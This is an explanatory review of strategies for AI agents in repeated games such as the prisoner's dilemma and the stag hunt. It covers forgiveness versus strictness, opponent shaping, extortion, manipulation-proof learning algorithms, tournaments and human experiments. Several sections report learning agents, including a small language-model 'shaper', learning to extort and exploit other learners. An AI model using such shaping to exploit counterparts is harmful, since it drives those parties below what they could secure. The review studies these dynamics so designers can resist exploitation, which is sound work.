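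Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. The second, their own predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the moves and payoffs of a match. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and is more likely to choose the move with the better predicted payoff. They first trained the network on 200,000 matches between random strategies, then put it through 30 phases of play and retraining.

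Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested two changes to the set-up, and each led to mutual defection. In one version, they told the agents whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy, so the agents no longer had to work this out during the match. In the other, they removed the random strategies, so the agents no longer had a variety of partners to adapt to.

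These comparisons show that adapting to unknown partners matters, but they don't show why. An agent that adapts can be exploited, but it can also recognise a partner that returns cooperation, and both changes remove the need for either. Weis and colleagues therefore also built up the result in stages:

1. They trained an agent against random strategies only. It learned to identify its partner within a match and switch to the best reply.
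2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, keeping the larger share of the gains.
3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each one's play drew more cooperation from the other during the match, and training then reinforced the change until both mostly cooperated.
4. The mixed pool combines these pressures. The random strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and the other learning agents take advantage of that.

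Early in mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperated more later. They mostly defected once they identified a partner that didn't reciprocate.

The results were less consistent with A2C. In the second stage, the new A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the agent trained by prediction. Mutual cooperation pays only 1, so the frozen A2C agent failed the incentive test, and its own average can't have been higher than 0.5. In the third stage, some pairs of A2C agents reached cooperation but later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

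### Where the mechanism comes from

The explanation goes back to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes naive learners from learning-aware agents. Naive learners update often and treat everyone else as fixed. Learning-aware agents observe a partner over many of its updates, so they can learn how their own play changes what the partner learns. Influencing a partner's learning like this is called opponent shaping.

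A learning-aware agent that trained with naive learners learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. When two such extortioners then trained together, they learned to cooperate, because each could raise its own score only by cooperating more with the other. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. No agent in those groups could observe a partner learning, so none discovered that cooperating now could bring more cooperation later.

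The same account explains an older result from Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a 2018 method in which each agent calculates how its partner will update and takes that into account. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents rediscovered tit for tat. A later method, M-FOS, rediscovered extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperate if they look only a few of the partner's updates ahead, but if they look many updates ahead, each tries to extort the other and both score badly. An agent therefore has to meet partners that resist, as well as learn that others can be exploited, or it has no reason to stop extorting.

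Meulemans and colleagues also tried a richer game in which two players collect apples. The apples grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river, and each player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents trained with a mixture of partners divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods. Naive learners paired with a learning-aware agent did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more than they did with agents trained by the earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less fighting. A principal that cared only about its own payoff might accept that exploitation, but a designer who insists on the rival test could not.

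### Whether a deployed agent should stay exploitable

These experiments show that pressure from exploiters can move adaptable agents towards cooperation during training, but not that an agent should remain exploitable when it deals with strangers on someone's behalf. A loss to an extortioner is a training signal in the laboratory, but after deployment the principal bears the loss. The extortioner may also never face an equally capable partner that would make it change its behaviour.

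Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, measured how large the loss can be. They had copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, play a prisoner's dilemma in which a player scores 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round. The researchers then replaced one of them with a shaper. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round match, while the shaper kept a running count of outcomes over five matches and updated only after the last.

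The shaper averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.10. A fixed extortionate strategy leaves a partner that responds sensibly with at least 1 point, but this learner ended up far below its security value. The shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly stopped. It succeeded against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though it took longer with those that cooperated less at first.

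Shaping can also help both players when their interests are closer. In the stag hunt, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points, and most runs ended in the worse equilibrium. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. Whether a shaper helps or exploits a learner depends on the shaper's payoffs, which the learner's designer does not control.

An obvious precaution against exploitation is to stop the agent from learning once training ends. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent frozen in this way can still lead independent learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have settled on defection. The paper's agents train on their own rewards, without access to anyone else's policy.

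Piche and colleagues found something similar with language models, which started out fairly cooperative but became greedy in all three games they tried after ordinary reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict the suggestion by Weis and colleagues that large language models could learn to cooperate through standard training because they already adapt in context. But Piche and colleagues didn't include a pool of random strategies in training, and Weis and colleagues' agents also defected without one. The two experiments therefore don't show whether training with a mixed pool would lead language models to cooperate.

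Piche and colleagues succeeded with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to the usual training update. The term reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing worse. Over many matches, this teaches the agent to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. The agent needs information about the partner's rewards only during training. When Piche and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new greedy learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation.

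Training a new learner against a frozen agent is the right kind of test, because the learner is in effect searching for the best reply to that agent. A more capable attacker might still find an exploit that the learner missed. Weis and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the agent from their first stage, but not against the agents from the full mixed pool, so whether those agents would resist extortion is an open question. Freezing their weights does not settle it, because the victim in the second stage was already frozen and lost by adapting within the match.

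Training agents against exploiters seems to make them harder to exploit. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups of six agents that share resources and measures how much a newly trained free-rider can gain, using a ratio where 1 means no gain. The ratio was about 1.2 to 1.5 for agents trained against an exploiter that kept learning, and 1.8 to 2.2 for those trained against a fixed one. Training against several learning exploiters instead of one made little difference. A free-rider could still gain from even the better agents, so this kind of training reduces exploitation without providing a strict guarantee.

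When moves can go wrong, adaptation on both sides can also lead to lasting conflict. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents try to infer whether a partner's defection was hostile or accidental. If an agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, its partner correctly sees the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind. The same agent recovers against tit for tat, because tit for tat has no beliefs about its partner that an accident could change. Weis and colleagues' matches had no execution errors, so their agents never faced this problem.

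### Learning that nobody can manipulate

Some agents have to keep learning after deployment because prices or customers change. Their designers can look for a learning algorithm that gives a partner nothing to gain by shaping what the agent learns. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) analyses a learner that commits to an algorithm and a partner that knows the algorithm and plans the whole match around it.

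Many standard no-external-regret algorithms can be manipulated. Multiplicative weights, for example, gradually favours the actions with the highest total payoffs so far. A partner can spend half the match making one action do well for the learner and then switch, while the learner still relies on the old record. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite an auction result in which a seller exploits this weakness to take everything a bidder would have gained.

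A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, prevents this. It requires that, in the rounds where the learner used any given action, no other action would have done noticeably better. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games*, Collina and Schneider sketch why this works. If the rounds of a match are grouped by the learner's action, the action in each group is nearly the best reply to the partner's average play in that group. In one of these groups, the partner earned the most per round. It could have played that group's average mixture throughout, and the learner would have learned the same reply. Changing tactics over time therefore gains the partner nothing. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds the converse, that any algorithm that has no external regret and can't be manipulated must also have no swap regret.

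Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that these algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, which here means that no other algorithm earns at least as much against every possible partner and clearly more against some. Multiplicative weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a learner can have both properties and still defect forever. Collina and Schneider note that with only two actions, an algorithm without external regret automatically has no swap regret. The learner that defected at the start of this section was therefore already impossible to manipulate, and it is also Pareto-optimal. It earns 1 point a round with a partner that would have kept cooperating with tit for tat, which would have earned 3. But tit for tat doesn't count as better overall, because some possible partner might prefer to cooperate whatever happens, and the defector would earn 5 a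 round from that partner while tit for tat earned 3. One such partner is enough to rule out tit for tat as an overall improvement, however rare that partner is in practice.

Demanding strict unexploitability can also leave agents worse off outside the prisoner's dilemma. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to work on contracts in which both the learner and its partner do better if the learner uses an algorithm that can be manipulated. The partner can then lead the learner to an arrangement they would not reach if the learner only ever responded to steady play.

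They suggest that a designer start with the outcomes that an algorithm with no swap regret makes available to its partner, then add others that would benefit the learner. This method still requires the learner to have no external regret, so it rules out lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also show that some algorithms with high regret are Pareto-optimal, so a designer could give up the regret guarantee without necessarily choosing a dominated algorithm.

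## How much depends on the partners an agent meets

A guarantee against every possible partner gives the rarest partner as much weight as the most common one. Defenders of strictness expect a fair number of partners to exploit any weakness, while defenders of forgiveness mostly expect agents like their own, which try to cooperate but sometimes make mistakes. A designer who can estimate the mix of partners can work out which strategy will earn more.

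### The break-even share of defectors

Suppose that every partner either uses the agent's own strategy or always defects, that errors are rare and that matches are long. Tit for tat then averages 2.25 points with its own kind and 1 with a defector. Generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 averages almost 3 with its own kind and 0.67 with a defector. If d is the share of partners that always defect, the forgiving agent earns more when

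3(1 − d) + 0.67d > 2.25(1 − d) + d

The agent gains 0.75 points a round with each copy and loses 0.33 with each defector, so it comes out ahead as long as d, the share of defectors, is below 0.75/(0.75 + 0.33), or about 69%. With q = 0.1, it loses 0.1 to each defector, and the limit rises to about 88%.

The limits are this high only because the matches are long. The next table repeats the calculation for q = 0.1 with matches of different lengths, assuming that 1% of all moves go wrong.

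| Rounds per match | Tit for tat with its copy | Generous tit for tat with its copy | Share of defectors above which tit for tat earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 14% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 2.92 | 62% |
| 200 | 2.46 | 2.91 | 82% |
| Very many | 2.25 | 2.91 | 87% |

Fewer than one in five of the ten-round matches between copies contain a mistake, and when one does, it often ends before either agent forgives. But a defector gains from forgiveness as early as the second round, so the strict agent does better in short matches.

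The calculation treats d as fixed, but d could fall if defectors notice that they would earn more by cooperating, or rise if others learn that an agent is easy to exploit once.

### Living off other agents' forgiveness

So far each agent has met only copies of itself and defectors, but a deployed agent also meets agents that other people have built. If tit for tat meets generous tit for tat and one of them defects by mistake, they alternate defections until the generous agent responds to one by cooperating. Cooperation then resumes, although the strict agent has done nothing to restore it. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) likewise cites simulations in which noise does less damage if at least one of the two players is generous.

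The next table gives the long-run averages for q = 1/3 when 1% of moves go wrong. The last column ignores mistakes.

| Agent | With tit for tat | With generous tit for tat | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.97 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 0.67 |

A strict agent earns as much with forgiving partners as forgiving agents earn with each other. Against defectors, it earns a third of a point more per round than a forgiving agent does. A company that looked only at its own results would therefore replace its forgiving agent with a strict one, and so would its competitors.

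The advantage disappears once strict agents start meeting each other, because each then earns 2.25 instead of the 2.92 a forgiving agent would have earned. If 20% of partners are defectors, strict agents earn more than forgiving ones only until about 10% of all partners are strict. Beyond that, strict agents lose more through conflicts with each other than they gain by being strict with defectors.

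Partners that forgive only a little are harder to take advantage of. If the others use q = 0.1, a strict agent averages 2.86 with them, while they average 2.91 with each other. Conflicts last longer when only one side can end them, and this lowers the strict agent's payoff too. Even the first strict agent in such a population earns more than the rest only if more than about 35% of its partners are defectors. This is another reason for a designer to keep forgiveness well below the safe limit.

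### What tournaments show about the field

In a tournament, an agent meets many types of partner instead of the two types above. Academics and computer hobbyists entered 63 programs in Axelrod's second tournament, reported in 1980, and tit for tat won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Each pair of programs played five matches of 63 to 308 rounds.

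Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions, with an average of 2.88 points a round. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won another 31%. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues then added up to four of 209 other strategies in every combination, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat was still the most frequent winner, however many they added. A few added strategies made little difference as long as most of the field had been written with tit for tat in mind.

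Noise made a much bigger difference. When 1% of moves went wrong, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) had found the opposite in an earlier tournament with noise, where the effective strategies were generous and cooperated more than their partners did. Strict reciprocity, in the form of tit for tat, coped badly with noise in both tournaments, but the results differ on what should replace it.

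The mix of competing programs may explain the difference. Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that many would have added a way to forgive mistakes if the rules had mentioned noise. But Wu and Axelrod's results suggest that generous programs should have benefited from opponents unprepared for noise. Perhaps the field contained too few good generous programs. When Knight and colleagues added the entrants from a later tournament and ran the games without noise, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first, Borufsen's program second, generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. Less than 1% separated first place from fourth.

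Borufsen's program falls between strictness and forgiveness. It normally plays much like tit for tat, but it has routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 moves, it checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time. In a tournament of 272 strategies, played without noise, it came sixteenth, the highest of Axelrod's entrants. Most of the strategies ranked above it had been tuned by automated training. These cooperated with other strong players and apparently exploited weak ones.

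*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) looks at the problem more generally and concludes that noise creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being unexploitable. It also finds that noise can help certain nice strategies.

For a designer of AI agents, the main weakness of tournaments is that they count every entrant equally, while in a real market one company's agent might account for half of all meetings. Supporters of strictness also worry most about programs trained specifically to beat an agent, and nobody in these tournaments trained one to beat the winner. Trained strategies did well in the largest field, which suggests that programs built by automated search would change the rankings.

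### Why the size of the population matters

Murase and Baek, like the 2018 review by Hilbe and colleagues, note that partner strategies do well in large populations, while rival strategies do well in head-to-head matches. This is because a strategy spreads when it earns more than the others around it, and holding down one other player's payoff gives less of an advantage when there are many players.

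The payoffs here are those from the last table, with q = 1/3 and 1% errors. In a population of one strict agent and one forgiving agent, the strict agent earns 2.97 and the forgiving agent 2.92, so the strict agent tends to spread. If a second strict agent joins, the forgiving agent still earns 2.92 with each of the others. Each strict agent earns 2.97 with the forgiving agent but only 2.25 with the other strict agent, an average of 2.61. The forgiving agent now earns the most, although it plays the same way as before.

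The same applies when a constant defector enters a forgiving population. Against agents with q = 0.1, the defector averages 1.4 and each of them averages 0.9. It therefore outscores a single such agent, but two of them earn 3 with each other, so each averages (3 + 0.9)/2 = 1.95 and outscores the defector. Agents with q = 1/3 lose more to the defector, so it takes at least four of them to stay ahead of it.

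A lone forgiving agent among defectors earns less than they do, however large the population, so it needs others like it to out-earn them. In a large population without errors, agents with q = 0.1 earn more than constant defectors once they make up about 6% of it.

Two firms competing for one market are therefore like a population of two, where a rival strategy makes sense, while a purchasing agent with thousands of suppliers is in a large population.

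In these models, strategies spread gradually, by chance and imitation. AI agents can change much faster. A software update can replace the strategy of half the population overnight, and a company may choose the new strategy as a matter of policy rather than because it was earning the most. Researchers can use the models to find which mixtures of strategies are stable, but not to predict which mixture agents will be released into.

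### People who cannot tell accidents from attacks

Experiments test whether people respond to forgiveness as the theory assumes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a noisy prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. After each round, the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had changed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 1.5 and 4 times as much.

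When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time, versus 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. At the lowest benefit, where constant defection is the only equilibrium, they kept cooperating after a first defection only 29% of the time.

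Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies the players had used, then calculated how much each strategy would earn against that mix. The next table gives the expected points per match. Nobody seems to have used the strategy in the last row.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
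| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect first, then tit for two tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

The ranking almost reverses between the first column and the last. When cooperation was worth little, more than 40% of players used uncooperative strategies, and patience greatly reduced earnings. Tit for two tats earned 24% more than grim trigger when cooperation was worth most.

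However, tit for two tats earned only 2% more than tit for tat in that column. Matches were short, and almost two thirds of the players would overlook a first defection, so tit for tat could benefit from their leniency. These results are strong evidence against never forgiving, but much weaker evidence for forgiving more than tit for tat does.

The last row matters more for software than it did for these players. Tit for two tats fails the incentive test because a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points with the standard payoffs. In the two columns with the highest benefits, a player who defected once at the start and then played tit for two tats could have earned slightly more than with any strategy in use. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such strategies may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and the possible gain was small.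 A program trained to find the best reply wouldn't be limited by those intuitions, so an agent that is safe with people only because they don't try to exploit it may not be safe with other agents.

### Whether generosity pays the generous side

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested generosity more directly. In each of 53 rounds, a participant and a partner could give each other up to 10 coins. Each coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the other player. The partner was really a program that returned either as many coins as it had last received or one more. In the conditions with noise, eight gifts were two coins smaller than intended.

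Without noise, participants gave the strict program an average of 7.63 coins and the generous one 6.77, a difference that could be due to chance. With noise, gifts to the strict program fell to between 4.60 and 5.47 coins, depending on whose gifts the noise affected. The generous program still received between 6.30 and 6.81. Participants also described it as kinder and less selfish.

The benefit of generosity went mostly to the participants. Averaged over all conditions, the generous program and the strict one earned about the same, 7.97 and 7.86 guilders a round. Participants earned about 8.80 with the generous program and 7.72 with the strict one. Judging from the average gifts, generosity gained the program about 0.3 guilders a round with noise and cost it about 0.6 without. A principal who cares only about its own payoff would therefore want to know how noisy the channel is before giving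 the extra coin.

Giving only one extra coin also limits the possible loss. Against someone who never gives, the generous program would earn 4.5 guilders a round and the strict one 5. Van Lange and colleagues warn that generosity is likely to fail where most people want to outdo each other, and few of their participants seem to have tried to exploit it. The participants were also playing for hypothetical money that bought chances in a raffle, so the experiment provides little evidence about partners with a strong financial reason to look for weaknesses.

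Klapwijk and Van Lange later had 204 people take turns delivering parcels with a programmed partner, and roadblocks sometimes delayed the partner's deliveries. Over eight rounds, the delays did not significantly reduce how much people cooperated overall, but people trusted the partner less. Trust may fall before cooperation does, so an agent that monitors only its partner's moves could notice the problem late.

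### How people respond to extortion

A rival can also use a strategy designed to take more than an equal share. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs and were not told what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs used extortionate zero-determinant strategies and two used generous ones. A student would earn the most against any of the four by always cooperating.

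Both extortioners earned more than the students they played, as their strategies guarantee. But they earned only 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents for the generous programs. Students cooperated 34% of the time with the extortioners and 68% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

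The students were willing to pay to punish an unfair partner, and more than half said equality had influenced their decisions. A software partner trained only to raise its own score would behave more like the simulated partners of Press and Dyson, which gave in. People also gave in more readily in the experiment mentioned earlier, where they knew they were playing a computer. An extortionate agent might therefore do better with other programs, or people who know it is a program, than it would with these students.

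When people do the extorting themselves, the outcome depends on their position. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) used a version of the game that allowed replacement and gave some players more power than others. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, while the extortioners' partners earned only 16.1. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extortionate players beat their partners but earned less than generous players until the researchers added a bonus of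 10 euros. A large platform whose customers have no alternative resembles the powerful players more than the programs in the 2014 experiment.

### Facing a partner that never forgives

Strictness could still be worthwhile if partners understood the threat and never tested it. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told students and online workers that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger and explained exactly how it worked. Each player got 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 120 and the other got 15. Players also knew the probability δ that the match would continue after each round. A player who wanted the most points should always cooperate if δ was above 0.5 and always defect if it was below.

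Only 1–3% of the people in each of the three groups tested did this throughout, but most responded to the threat at the start of a match. Among students in the baseline experiment, 10% cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.1, and 76% when it was 0.7. But many players who began by cooperating later defected because they guessed that the match was about to end, and they did this more often as they gained experience. With δ = 0.7, a player who defects this way gains 45 points at once but loses an average of 105 points in later rounds. The computer loses 60 points at once and another 105 later, if both sides defect from then on.

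Between 40% and 54% of the people in each group also cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the computer could no longer respond by cooperating. They got 15 points in those rounds and the computer got 120. An agent that never forgives can profit from a confused partner, but it can't restore cooperation when the partner cooperates again, whereas tit for tat would have cooperated in the next round.

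People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made fewer of these mistakes, so the threat would probably work better on capable software, provided the software knows its partner's strategy, as the players here did. An agent that hasn't been told grim trigger's rule can discover that grim trigger never forgives only by defecting, after which grim trigger won't cooperate with it again. The experiment also had no errors in carrying out moves, so no player lost a cooperative partner by accident.

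## Safe equilibria and efficient equilibria

A designer who can't estimate what partners will do can still have the agent choose the action with the best worst case. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action leads to the only equilibrium. Many other games have several equilibria, and two cautious agents can end up in a bad one even when neither would gain by cheating the other.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

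| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 for the agent, 4 for the other | 0 for the agent, 3 for the other |
| Agent hunts hare | 3 for the agent, 0 for the other | 3 for the agent, 3 for the other |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hare separately. The security value is 3, and only hunting hare guarantees it. An agent that must guarantee itself 3 in every meeting therefore hunts hare, and two such agents get 3 each instead of the 4 they would each get from hunting stag. An agent that instead acts on a belief that the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, so it should do so if p is above 3/4.

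The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways of ranking such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, as hunting stag together does here. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hunting hare together is risk-dominant.

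A hunter left alone with the stag loses 3 points, but its partner doesn't profit, because taking the hare earns the partner 3 points, one less than helping would have. Hunting stag therefore passes the incentive test but fails the security and rival tests. A strict agent is guarding against a partner who is confused or who expects the agent to take hare. If both agents are strict, each is right to expect the other to take hare.

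When a game is repeated, an agent needs much less confidence in its partner to justify trying to cooperate. Suppose an agent hunts stag in the first round and switches to hare for good if its partner didn't do the same. Over ten rounds it risks 3 points to gain 10, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of a willing partner is above 3/13, or about 23%. This strategy passes a security test on long-run averages but violates a guarantee that applies to every round.

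Uncertainty about the game can have the same effect as uncertainty about the partner. The economist Rasmusen notes that coordination games have several equilibria even if the players can communicate, but slight uncertainty about the game can leave only the risk-dominant one.

To see why, suppose that the value of a hare varies and each hunter estimates it with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 takes hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just below 4 faces an even chance that the other's estimate is above 4. Stag is then worth at most about 2, so this hunter also takes hare. The same reasoning applies to progressively lower estimates until the hare is worth only 2. If the hare is worth 3, both hunters therefore take it, although each is almost certain that hunting stag together would yield more.

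### Punishment when nobody has cheated

When agents in a repeated game can't see each other's actions clearly, they have to punish bad signals instead of defections, so they sometimes punish players who cooperated. These mistaken punishments reduce payoffs under both tit for tat and grim trigger, and economists wanted to know whether better strategies could avoid the loss altogether.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members agree to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price could come from a firm secretly producing more or from weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then limit output again.

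No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know it. They still carry out the price war because cheating would be profitable if they did not respond to low prices.

The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs give an idea of the cost. Suppose that the players see only a shared signal, which is bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 50% of the time when one defects. A defection gains 2 points and raises the chance of a bad signal by 40 percentage points. To deter it, each bad signal must cost a player 2/0.4 = 5 points in later rounds. Honest players get a bad signal in one round out of ten, so they lose half a point per round and average 2.5 instead of 3. In general:

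loss per round = gain from defecting × chance of a false alarm ÷ rise in the chance of a bad signal

Very patient players would inflict this punishment by defecting together for about 3.3 rounds after each bad signal. Less patient ones need longer punishments, and if δ is below 10/13, or about 0.77, even permanent defection isn't enough. Without noise, grim trigger needs only a δ of 1/2.

Once deterrence is possible, better signals reduce the loss, but more patience doesn't, since δ isn't in the formula. If false alarms occurred in 1% of honest rounds instead of 10%, the players would lose only about 0.04 points per round.

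*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) proved that in some games every equilibrium has a loss of this kind. Two partners work on a joint venture without seeing each other's effort. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Each partner's payoff is 1 if the venture succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus qa², where a is that partner's effort. The table uses q = 2.8, the case plotted in the paper.

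| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single venture | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best equilibrium when ventures repeat | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient outcome | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

In the best equilibrium, each partner works so hard that the venture can't fail. If it ever did, both would permanently drop to the single-venture effort. They never have to carry out this threat, but they overwork to avoid triggering it.

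The efficient effort is out of reach because enforcing it would reduce payoffs too much. At that level, the burden of a little more effort is twice its direct benefit to the partner making it, so each failure has to lower that partner's future payoff by another whole point. Honest partners would still fail 29% of the time, so these losses would average 0.286 and reduce each partner's payoff from 0.357 to about 0.07, much less than they would get without enforcement.

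The limit of 0.300 holds no matter how patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all. If they cared only about long-run averages, they could reach any efficient outcome that gave both of them more than the single-venture equilibrium does.

### Signals that show who was at fault

The partners cannot tell from a failure who caused it. Radner and colleagues explain that a player whose effort is hidden must be rewarded after good outcomes as well as punished after bad ones. If only one player's effort is hidden, the other can give up some of their own payoff to provide the reward. If both players' efforts are hidden, both must be rewarded at once, which is possible only if they normally get less than the efficient payoff.

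*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when patient players can still come close to efficiency. The main condition is that a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another. Players can then shift payoffs from the likely deviator to the other player, which wastes much less than punishing both.

Suppose each move in the prisoner's dilemma has its own signal, which looks bad 10% of the time after cooperation and 50% of the time after defection. Whenever A's move looks bad, A owes B 5 points, and vice versa. Defecting then adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points of expected debt, which cancels the gain from defecting. Honest players accumulate debt at the same rate, so most of their debts cancel. Patient players can wait until the balance is large and then settle it by letting the creditor defect alone for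 a few rounds. The more patient they are, the less often they need to settle and the closer both get to 3 points.

The blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010) quotes the 1994 paper's reply to the two earlier results, which is that the partnership example depends on having few possible outcomes relative to the number of possible actions, and that the cartel's equilibrium is inefficient only because it treats all the firms alike. For software agents, a log that records which side missed a deadline is therefore much more valuable than one that records only that a deal fell through.

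The recovery is delicate, however. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* concludes that "efficiency and incentives are no longer compatible" if the players' incentives must hold for every set of signal probabilities close to the assumed one. The debt scheme illustrates the difficulty. If A's honest moves actually look bad 12% of the time and B's 10%, A falls behind by 0.1 points per round. The debts stop cancelling, and A has to keep making up for errors that aren't its fault. Players who knew the exact rates could correct for this.

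Cooperation in large groups also requires enough information about each member. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show that if players discount the future too quickly relative to the amount of information monitoring can carry about each of them, every equilibrium is close to what they would do if they ignored the future. This limit comes from noise alone, and no choice of strategy avoids it.

### Equilibria that do not depend on beliefs

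In all these examples, the players see the same signals. Often, though, each player has only its own record and doesn't know what the other's contains. This is called private monitoring, and it caused the problem when two contrite tit-for-tat players disagreed about who was in good standing. To choose a best reply, an agent would have to work out what its partner probably saw, what the partner thinks the agent saw, and so on.

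*Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2005) studies equilibria in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has observed. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can usually meet this requirement by keeping each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An indifferent player doesn't need to guess what its partner saw, because the answer wouldn't change what it should do.

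One of Press and Dyson's score-fixing strategies illustrates the idea in an endless game without errors. The agent cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 2/3 after it cooperated alone, 1/2 after its partner cooperated alone and 1/3 after mutual defection. Its partner averages exactly 3 whatever the partner does. Two copies of the agent cooperate throughout and get 3 each, but a constant defector also gets 3 and leaves the agent with 0.5. The agent becomes robust to its partner's beliefs by giving up any way to lower the partner's score for defecting, so it fails the security and rival tests and only just passes the incentive test.

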